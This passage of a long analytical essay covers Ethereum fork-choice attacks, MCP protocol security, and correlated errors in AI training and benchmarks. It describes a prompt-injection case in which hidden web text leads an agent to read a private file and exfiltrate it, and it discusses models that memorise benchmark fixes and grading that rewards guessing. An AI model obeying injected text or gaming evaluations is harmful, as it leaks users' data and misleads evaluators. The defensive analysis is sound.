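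Dropping the rule that counts only each validator's latest vote would have exposed Gasper to another attack from the same paper, the avalanche attack. In the paper's simplified example, the attacker holds back six blocks and publishes them as a wide cluster when honest validators have built six of their own. The cluster weighs as much as the honest chain and displaces it. Only two of the attacker's blocks become part of the chain, so he re-signs the other four with a new predecessor and uses them again, then does the same with two of those. In total, his six blocks displace 12 honest ones. A Bitcoin miner could not reuse blocks this way, because each copy would need new proof of work.

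In March 2022, the developers changed the fork choice so that a client stops counting a validator's votes once it has proof that the validator voted twice in a slot. After the proof has spread, both halves remove the same votes and can agree again. The attacker's validators also face slashing.

The evidence for these attacks comes from models. Neu and colleagues wrote code to simulate the original balancing attack, and the 2021 version was simulated using measured network delays. They gave a worked example of the double-vote attack and wrote proof-of-concept code for the avalanche attack. They did not carry out any of the attacks on the live network.

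The live chain stopped finalising blocks twice in May 2023, the second time for about an hour. The Prysm and Teku clients had become overloaded processing certain old votes. The rules did not require clients to handle those votes so inefficiently, and other clients kept working.

### Further attacks and quiet repairs

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake under Scrutiny* (2022) separates attacks that divide validators between two branches from bouncing attacks, which make validators switch back and forth between branches. The bouncing attack was known by 2019 and targeted the finality layer. Developers added a fix but later removed it because it made the rules much more complicated and an attacker could get around it by giving honest validators different views. They also judged the attack very hard to set up.

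In the first half of 2022, researchers found that a proposer in the first slot of an epoch could remove up to nine blocks from the end of the previous epoch. A related flaw allowed reorganisations of any length at the start of an epoch. Both flaws came from an earlier repair that made the fork-choice rule discard branches incompatible with the finality layer. The developers distributed fixes in ordinary client updates and published the details only after the Capella upgrade in 2023, which required every operator to update. This coordinated disclosure was easier because a fork-choice change does not alter which blocks are valid.

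*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) describes attacks that need only one malicious proposer and no double votes. The proposer uses the rewards for timely votes to pressure other validators into supporting a branch that removes honest blocks. If the threat works, the proposer does not have to break the protocol's rules and so cannot be slashed. Careful implementation cannot remove the incentive, as with selfish mining in Bitcoin.

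### View-merge

The main proposal for replacing the boost makes attesters adopt the honest proposer's view of the votes instead of adding weight to the proposer's block. *View-merge as a replacement for proposer boost* explains the process:

1. Shortly before a slot begins, attesters stop adding new votes to their counts and store them for later.
2. The proposer keeps counting until the slot begins, then publishes a block and a list of the votes used to choose its branch.
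3. Attesters add the listed votes to their counts before they vote.

If messages arrive within the time between the first two steps, the proposer has every vote that the attesters have. After the merge, they all have the same votes and choose the same branch, no matter when the attacker released his own votes. An honest block therefore gets all the honest votes in its slot. This also requires the listed votes to fully determine the result of the fork-choice rule, which they did not do under the old treatment of double votes.

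View-merge gives malicious proposers no extra weight, because they can only add genuine votes. It also makes reorganisations harder. An attacker with 20 per cent of the stake needs two slots in a row to remove the next honest block under a boost of 40, but three under view-merge. With enough consecutive slots the attacker can still succeed, by saving votes from several committees.

The proposer boost would be easier to exploit when many validators are offline. The boost is fixed at 40 per cent of the expected committee weight, so if fewer than 40 per cent of validators take part, it outweighs all the votes for the previous block and any proposer can remove that block.

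When the proposal appeared, more than 13,000 validators voted in each slot, which made listing every vote difficult. Ethereum combined the votes into summaries to handle this volume, and a proposer could list those instead. But a dishonest validator could issue two summaries that covered different voters, so clients would have to record where each vote came from and discard votes they had received only through that validator.

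### Goldfish and single-slot finality

*Goldfish* (2022) combines view-merge with votes that expire after one slot, so an attacker cannot save them for a long reorganisation. Its designers built a prototype and proved that, when most validators are honest and messages arrive on time, the protocol is secure and honest proposals stay in the chain. *Towards Single Slot Finality* (2024) notes that Goldfish uses longer slots with three stages, for proposing, voting and merging views. Goldfish would replace only LMD GHOST, so Ethereum would still need a finality layer.

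The proof depends on messages arriving on time. If the network is disrupted for longer than a slot, votes can expire before other validators count them, and the chain loses their support. *SoK* (2025), a survey of faster finality, considers Goldfish impractical for this reason. LMD GHOST keeps old votes, which makes some attacks possible but also helps the chain survive a disruption.

Under single-slot finality, a block would become final within its own slot instead of after about 13 minutes. In one approach, every validator votes in every slot. An attacker could then no longer accumulate votes from several committees, because only each validator's latest vote would count. Preventing balancing attacks would still require a separate defence such as view-merge. The network would also have to process 32 times as many votes per slot, or more than 400,000 based on the number of validators in 2022.

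Neu and colleagues had proposed another replacement in 2020. Validators would run an existing protocol that keeps working when many of them are offline, and a second protocol would finalize snapshots of its ledger. Neu and colleagues proved that the finalized ledger stays consistent even when the network splits, provided attackers control less than a third of the validators. The longer, provisional ledger is secure if messages arrive on time and fewer than half of the active validators are malicious. Unlike Gasper, this design came with a proof that covered the two protocols combined.

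None of these designs had replaced Gasper by June 2026. *Gloas -- Fork Choice*, Ethereum's draft rules for a planned upgrade, kept the boost and the discounting of double votes. It added an exception that denies a block the boost if the block builds on a weakly supported block from the previous slot and that slot's proposer also published a rival block early enough. Ethereum's list of specifications marked Gloas as unstable and gave no activation date.

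### Patching or replacing Gasper

Gasper's record is one reason to patch it rather than replace it. Edgington calls it "good enough" in practice, and the published attacks on voting mainly delay finality or remove recent blocks. They do not let a small attacker reverse a finalised block. The repairs have raised the share of stake needed for a short reorganisation from under 0.1 per cent to about 20 per cent in the cases the boost was designed for. Replacing the protocol would require every client team to implement a new design, with new flaws that they would all share. Goldfish has a security proof, but its sensitivity to network disruption is a good reason for caution.

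Patches have repeatedly left flaws in place or introduced new ones. The proposer boost did not stop the double-vote attack, and it gave malicious proposers extra influence. The rule that discarded incompatible branches made new reorganisations possible. The fork-choice specification grew from 96 lines in 2019 to 576, and each addition makes the interactions harder to check. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, blames much of this complexity on the connection between the fork-choice rule and the finality layer. Researchers have recently tried to prove particular properties formally, such as that an honest validator can never cast a vote punishable by slashing. Such a proof would not rule out balancing attacks, just as the proof of WPA2's handshake did not rule out the reuse of packet numbers.

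Patching is reasonable while the attacks remain expensive and no replacement handles both malicious timing and ordinary network failures well. It is weaker as a long-term plan because developers chose most of the repairs in response to particular attacks, without proving the whole protocol secure. View-merge is probably the best first step, since it would remove the boost's main weakness without replacing the finality layer. The teams would still have to release it together to avoid another split like the one in May 2022.

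## Shared interfaces for AI agents and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Developers used to write a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. Linking 10 applications to 100 tools could require 1,000 connections. If they all follow one protocol, each application and tool needs only one piece of connecting software, or 110 in total. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024.

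An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or code editor, and runs an MCP client for each server. A typical exchange has four steps.

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns their names, descriptions in ordinary language, and the inputs they need.
2. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the user's request.
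3. The model picks a tool and writes the inputs, and the client sends the call to the server.
4. The server does the work and returns a result, which the host can add to the text the model reads.

Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of users is much smaller.

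Rival companies build the models and thousands of other developers build the servers, much as separate groups build the browsers and web servers that follow one web standard. But many developers use the official MCP kits instead of writing the protocol code themselves, just as many DNS vendors shipped the same resolver, BIND, so there are fewer independent implementations than products. A flaw that appears in many MCP products may therefore come from the specification, from a shared kit, or from mistakes that separate teams made in their own applications.

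### Security changes in the current version

The current specification, the fifth release, is dated 28 July 2026. Several of its security changes concern how a client gets permission to use a remote server. The client sends the user to an authorization server, which confirms the user's consent and returns a one-time code that the client exchanges for an access token. A client that uses several authorization servers could mistakenly send a code issued by a legitimate server to one controlled by an attacker.

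The project's changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026), addresses this gap by having the authorization server include its name in its response. The client must compare that name with the one on record before using the authorization code. But the server is only advised (SHOULD) to include the name, and the client has to check it only if it is present, so both can conform and still lack the protection. Clients must also store credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them with another.

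The new version also removes sessions, which let a server keep information about a client between messages. Before the release, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri expected this to eliminate session hijacking at the protocol level but leave developers with more security work, as they wrote for Akamai in *The New MCP Specification*. A server that needs to keep information between calls can now give the client a reference to send back with later ones, and the server should check that nobody has altered the reference.

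MCP requests over HTTP now repeat the method and tool names in their headers so gateways can route them without reading the body. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that a mismatch between header and body could get past security controls. This is a parser differential like those behind request smuggling. The specification defines an error that servers can use to reject such mismatches.

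Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. The MCP project now keeps outdated features for at least twelve months before removing them, which gives developers time to upgrade but also prolongs the use of weaker methods.

### The dispute over starting local servers

A client can use a server on the same machine through stdio, the standard channels by which one process passes text to another. The client starts the server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that the official kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust run whatever command the configuration contains. If an application lets outsiders influence its configuration, they may be able to run commands on its machine.

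OX, a security company that sells software to detect the problem, estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. Its firmer evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms and that its work led to at least ten catalogued vulnerabilities in products built on MCP.

According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, declined to change the protocol and said developers were responsible for checking inputs. VentureBeat found no separate public statement from Anthropic and got no reply to its questions (*200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*). The newsletter Ninzaverse quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and a secure default. It also says that Google, Microsoft and the makers of two popular agent frameworks took similar positions. The quotation is second-hand, although flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*,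 a critical blog post, includes the opening words of the same reply.

Anthropic's position has a reasonable technical basis. A client cannot start a local program without running a command, and the owner of a computer may run any command on it. Under the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, the kits are not responsible for attacks between a client and the local server it has started, since the two may run with the same privileges. That exclusion does not quite fit OX's complaint, which is about outsiders choosing the command.

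OX argues that relying on every developer to check inputs is dangerous when the kits could do it for all of them. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap" (*Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*). OX wants the kits to run only commands from an approved list or a declared manifest, and claims that this would instantly protect every product built on them. Its own findings weaken that claim, because one of the vulnerable products already had an approved list and OX got around it. But the findings also show that some developers tried to take on the responsibility Anthropic assigned them and failed.

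An application can follow the specification and avoid this attack by accepting commands only from its owner. The flaw is therefore mainly in applications that let other people supply the configuration, though the permissive default in the shared kits made that mistake more likely and more harmful. OX calls the problem architectural, but its proposed fix would change the kits, not the protocol's messages. Safer defaults would still be worthwhile, because a change to the kits can reach far more products than OX can by reporting flaws one at a time.

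### Turning protocol text into a checkable model

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, look for gaps in the specifications themselves. Their system, AgentThread, covers MCP and four other protocols:

- Agent-to-Agent (A2A), through which agents delegate work to one another;
- the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which focuses on agents' identities;
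- the Agent Communication Protocol;
- the Agent Client Protocol, which gives coding agents access to a developer's files and tools.

AgentThread works in four stages.

1. The researchers collect each protocol's documents, message formats and code. Partly automated software extracts the rules and records who must follow each one, how binding it is and where it appears in the text.
2. The software converts the rules into actions with conditions and effects, written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves between states. If a rule has two possible readings, the model includes both.
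3. A program called TLC searches short sequences of actions by honest parties and attackers for one that breaks a security property, such as "no agent passes on more authority than it received".
4. Where possible, the researchers replay that sequence on real software to see whether the same thing happens.

Of the 55 combinations of eleven checks and five protocols, 35 failed, ten passed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures, and the other 23 are findings about the specifications only. The figure of 12 is uncertain because the paper's test summary lists implementation failures for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol that its main tally counts as specification-only. Every protocol fell short on keeping complete audit records and managing credentials.

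A failed check does not always mean that somebody broke a rule, so Zheng and colleagues classify failures by what the specification says.

| Text of the specification | Meaning of a failure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUST | A broken requirement | MCP servers must sanitise the output of tools, but the Python kit passed on five hostile test messages unchanged |
| SHOULD | A missed recommendation | MCP recommends limiting how long credentials last, but a credential can outlive its session |
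| No rule | A gap in the design | A2A does not limit how much authority an agent can pass on |

A program that ignores a recommendation, or has no rule to follow, can conform to the specification and still be vulnerable by default. Breaking a requirement is normally an implementation flaw, but the MCP example is less clear-cut. The requirement to sanitise text applies to servers, so a development kit that doesn't do it may be leaving the job to the server's developer. The three official example servers that the researchers tested also let hostile text through. More fundamentally, sanitising has no clear meaning for ordinary language, because a web page that quotes a malicious instruction may be an article about such instructions.

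### Failures between protocols

Zheng and colleagues also joined protocols in pairs, including MCP with itself, and found failures in 30 of 43 security checks across eight combined models. In one case, hostile text from an MCP tool reaches a program that uses A2A to assign work to other agents, and causes it to give one of them too much authority. Neither protocol keeps a complete record of what happened. MCP has no rule about authority in A2A, which in turn has no rule about where the text came from.

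The study's opening example, from the security company Snyk, needs only MCP. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page leads the model to read a private file through one server and send its contents out through another. Every message is valid, and each server could pass a security review on its own, because the failure comes from how the host uses them together. No protocol in the study made anyone responsible for that combined use. Replacing either server with an independently written one would not prevent the attack.

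The models are small. A typical one has three agents, or three sessions and three tools, and TLC examined sequences of at most 12 operations. This is enough to find a short attack, but passing a check does not prove that a larger system is safe. Zheng and colleagues chose the security properties themselves, so 30 out of 43 does not estimate how often real systems fail. They tested only two of the eight combinations with real software. Their work also predates the July 2026 specification, which removed the sessions in the credential example.

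### Official kits that differ from one another

The ten official kits, each for a different programming language, are the closest MCP has to independent implementations. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) compares them with a 2025 version of the specification, which contains 275 rules. Of these, 59 (21.5 per cent) are unconditional requirements, 78 are requirements that apply only in certain situations, and 138 are recommendations or options. The designers wanted the protocol to suit very different agents, so they left much of it optional.

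The researchers combined conventional code analysis with a language model and found 1,270 cases where a kit did not implement a rule. When they checked the results, about 14 per cent of the reported cases were wrong, which would leave around 1,090 real ones. They classed all but five of the 1,270 as potentially exploitable, so that label does little to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. Maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports the researchers submitted and gave five of them high priority, which is better evidence that some of the omissions matter.

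Yang and colleagues' main example is a recommendation that servers notify clients when the server's list of tools changes. The TypeScript kit sends this notice, but the Python kit does not. They argue that a malicious server could use the omission to slip hostile instructions into a tool's description. But a malicious server could suppress the notice whichever kit it used. For protection, the client would have to compare the new description with the one the user approved.

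*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the Python and TypeScript kits more closely, using the November 2025 specification. Its software compares the limits in MCP's machine-readable message format with those each kit enforces, then sends the kit an invalid message to confirm each suspected gap. A language model separately looks for violations of rules written in prose. Of the 39 suspected violations it flagged, only five survived further checks.

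Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit.

| Kind of gap | Python only | TypeScript only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message format | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Behaviour | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the gaps are failures to enforce format rules, such as accepting text that is not a valid web address where the specification requires one. The specification already has these rules, so the gaps are implementation flaws. Diversity helps with the gaps that only one kit has, but the overlap is larger than independent mistakes would produce. The message format has 254 limits, of which the Python kit missed 11 and the TypeScript kit 16. If each kit had missed limits at random, they would share 11 × 16 / 254, or about 0.7 on average, but they shared five. As in the 1986 experiment, some requirements seem easy for every team to miss.

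Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks in the project's own test suite, which missed these gaps mainly because it sends valid messages. Sun and colleagues then tested 32 public servers built with TypeScript, and all accepted two malformed addresses in their opening exchange. When they sent a malformed identifier in a request, 15 of the 21 servers that supported the feature rejected it, so some developers had evidently added checks that the kit lacked.

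The Model Context Protocol project coordinates repairs among the maintainers of its software development kits, since the kits can share a flaw. Under the project's guidance on reporting vulnerabilities, the maintainers who receive a report assess whether other kits have the same problem.

### The same server flaw in five organisations

Separate teams have also made the same mistake in their own servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports five fixes, by Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. In each case, the server accepted an address from an agent and sent a request there without checking where it led. Anyone who could influence the agent could therefore make the server contact an organisation's internal systems. The flaw in Google's server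 received a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10.

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who reported all five flaws, had argued in May 2026 that the cause was structural. He predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make the same mistake, and he regards the five cases as confirmation.

Mohiuddin's five successes confirm that unrelated teams make this mistake, but they are weak evidence that MCP causes it. Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and the results do not show how many servers avoided it. Web applications had the same weakness long before MCP existed. Safe servers were also clearly possible under the protocol. JPMorgan's server contained two similar tools, only one of which checked addresses against an approved list. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The more likely common cause is that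 developers trust input because it comes from their organisation's own agent, even though the agent may have taken it from a stranger's web page.

### Prompt injection

An agent can pass on a stranger's instructions because a language model reads all its input as a single stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions and web pages. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority, but neither measure guarantees that a model won't obey an instruction in the wrong part. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read, as in Snyk's example.

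MCP did not create this weakness, and no standard requires it. Rival developers all use the single stream because it lets one model follow instructions and understand documents. Rival processor makers similarly all adopted speculative execution. Training also gives different models some of the same errors, but even two models trained on entirely different text would have this weakness. Switching to another company's model may defeat a particular attack, but the attacker can try different wording.

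In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases, as programmers often do. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name and change what the database does. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. The Centre's reason for the warning was that language models have no equivalent separation and may never have one. It advised developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage they can do.

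Evidence on defences supports this advice. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had let almost no attacks through in their original evaluations. The following month, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model, with added safeguards, kept an adaptive attacker's success rate in web browsing to about 1 per cent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can place hostile text on many pages may need only one success.

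A more promising approach is to separate trusted from untrusted input in the software around the model. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks a security policy. In Snyk's example, the hidden text could not have added a step that reads files, because the model that wrote the program would not have received the page.

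CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, compared with 84 per cent for a system without the defence. Somebody also has to write the policies, and tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents are harder to plan in advance. An attacker can still make the second model return false information, such as a misleading summary. But the barrier does not depend on the model detecting an attack, so it works the same way whichever company built the model.

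This makes system design the best current defence for agents that can reach private data or take actions that are hard to reverse. MCP does not require it. In the version that Zheng and colleagues analysed, no rule stops text from a web page from leading to a file read, so each host's developers decide whether to prevent this.

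## Shared training and evaluation standards for AI models

AI companies train and test their models in similar ways, so a flaw in a common method could leave the same weakness in all of their models. Using models from several companies should protect against one company's mistakes, but the models could still share that weakness.

### What plays the part of a specification

No document defines a language model's output for every input, but training, published guidelines and benchmarks together define it in part. In pretraining, a developer adjusts the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model's answers using preference data, which record which of two answers people liked better, and grading rules, which award points for answers a computer can check. Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, such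 as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. They compare models on public benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

A training standard is only loosely comparable to a protocol standard. Training makes the intended behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and nobody can test a model on every possible conversation for compliance with a behaviour document. Two developers can also use the same objective on different text and get models that fail on different inputs. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ(x) becomes the proportion of models from competent developers that fail on input x. A flaw in a training standard usually leaves θ(x) below 1, so diversity should protect users better than it does against a flaw that a protocol requires implementations to include.

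### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents instead of students. The original specification was given to 69 combinations of language model, programming language and harness, which is the software that lets the model write files and run programs. The combinations used 23 models, five harnesses, and Python, Rust and Pascal. Each combination wrote one program, which had to pass 200 random tests, as in 1986. Of the 69, 48 passed, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

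Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The test statistic was 29.20, above the 2.576 threshold for rejecting independence.

Using a different harness made little difference to whether two programs failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different harnesses (55 per cent) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same harness (65 per cent).

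The researchers also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. About 68 per cent of trios had no failures, compared with 56 per cent of single programs, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

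The averages make voting look more effective than it was. One program's 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Voting masked that program's failures but was much less effective against faults that many programs shared. The 5,452 trios that failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419, so most trios either never failed or failed on nearly all the inputs that triggered a common fault. If failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

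The main shared fault was in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program computes the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2 and the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the limit is 3, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points do not fit. The specification stated the requirement clearly, so this was a coding mistake.

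Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points, but the specification does not specify whether to measure the interior angle or the angle on the other side. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic. However, the programs had to use a comparison function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal, which can make the answers differ in borderline cases. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, and the experiment recorded them as failing even though they arguably conformed to the specification. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which is true of the angle conditions but not of the circle conditions.

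Like the original experiment, this one could not have detected an error in the specification, because the reference program followed the same document. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only implementation faults.

### A grading rule that rewards guessing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a common grading rule encourages this. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero.

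Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave zero points for both abstentions and wrong answers. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Model B gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 10 right. B scores 70 and A scores 60, although B made 30 false statements and A made none. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

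They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the instructions. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

A guess gains points on average only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and B's score falls to 40, below A's. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties. They expect separate hallucination tests to help little, because a model that abstains would still do worse on the benchmarks that dominate the rankings.

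Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining, apart from the grading rule, produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

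Preference data may have a similar effect. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories.

A developer that trains for benchmark scores gets a model that guesses by default. The developer can train the model to abstain instead, but it will then rank below its rivals. The benchmark's rules reward behavior that their designers did not want, as happens in selfish mining.

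Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers is enough to make models abstain when they are unsure. They told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". With a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99 per cent. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and still got more than 10 per cent of answers wrong. Some of them may have been overconfident rather than indifferent to the penalty, but either way, new instructions on a benchmark would not by themselves have changed their behaviour.

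Mohamadi and colleagues reduced a small model's errors on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers during training. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent, while correct answers fell only from 88.6 to 87.6 per cent. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made a model abstain on every puzzle. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

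### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

A benchmark can also mark correct work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Developers commonly reported scores on the benchmark when they released new models.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another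 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features outside the description.

OpenAI chose these problems because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent. Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

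OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, evidently because they had seen those problems in training. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that rejects another model's correct fix, so developers who use the scores to choose between models are partly selecting for memorisation.

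OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some of its tests accepted incomplete fixes. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

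### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

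Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. If a benchmark lists the wrong option as correct, two models that pick the right one are scored as making the same mistake. Accurate models would do this more often than weak ones. Such errors may also affect the results in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which reports 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong, often with many of them choosing the same option.

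In a test on Colombian law, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

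Shared errors also distort results when one model grades another's answers, now a common way to save human effort. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It underrates more accurate models because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

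Some errors differ between models. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles, so anyone who compared the answers would have noticed a problem. The grading rule encourages models to guess but does not determine what they guess. Comparing answers is much less useful against a popular misconception, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that consistent errors can escape detection methods based on agreement. Attacks such as prompt injection can also carry over between models, though the extent varies with the attack and the models' safeguards.

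### Two checks with one set of definitions

Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, traces one shared error in detail. He counted discrepancies between two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit using two programs, one that read the catalogue files directly and one that queried a database built from them. The programs agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as in orbit and the other as gone. Both programs gave 932, and the figure after two corrections was 220.

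Both methods had imported the same list of status codes that meant "gone", and they treated every other code as "in orbit", including one that means an object has docked. One catalogue's record for the Gemini 8 spacecraft ends when the craft docks with another vehicle, while the other catalogue records its landing. Both records are correct, but the programs counted them as a contradiction.

Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to compute the count. In some trials he asked for an independent check, forbade shared code or supplied the catalogue's definitions of its codes. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions supplied. Only one program would have exposed the error, because it stopped and listed the catalogue codes it could not classify.

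The models all came from one company and did a single task, with the faulty code in front of them and no way to look anything up, so the results don't show how often models would repeat such errors elsewhere. They do show that models asked for independent code can write code that looks new but has the same error. Rovai recommends listing the definitions that two checks share and comparing each with its original source. Even that can fail, since he misread two codes in his first correction after consulting the documentation.

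### How much protection remains

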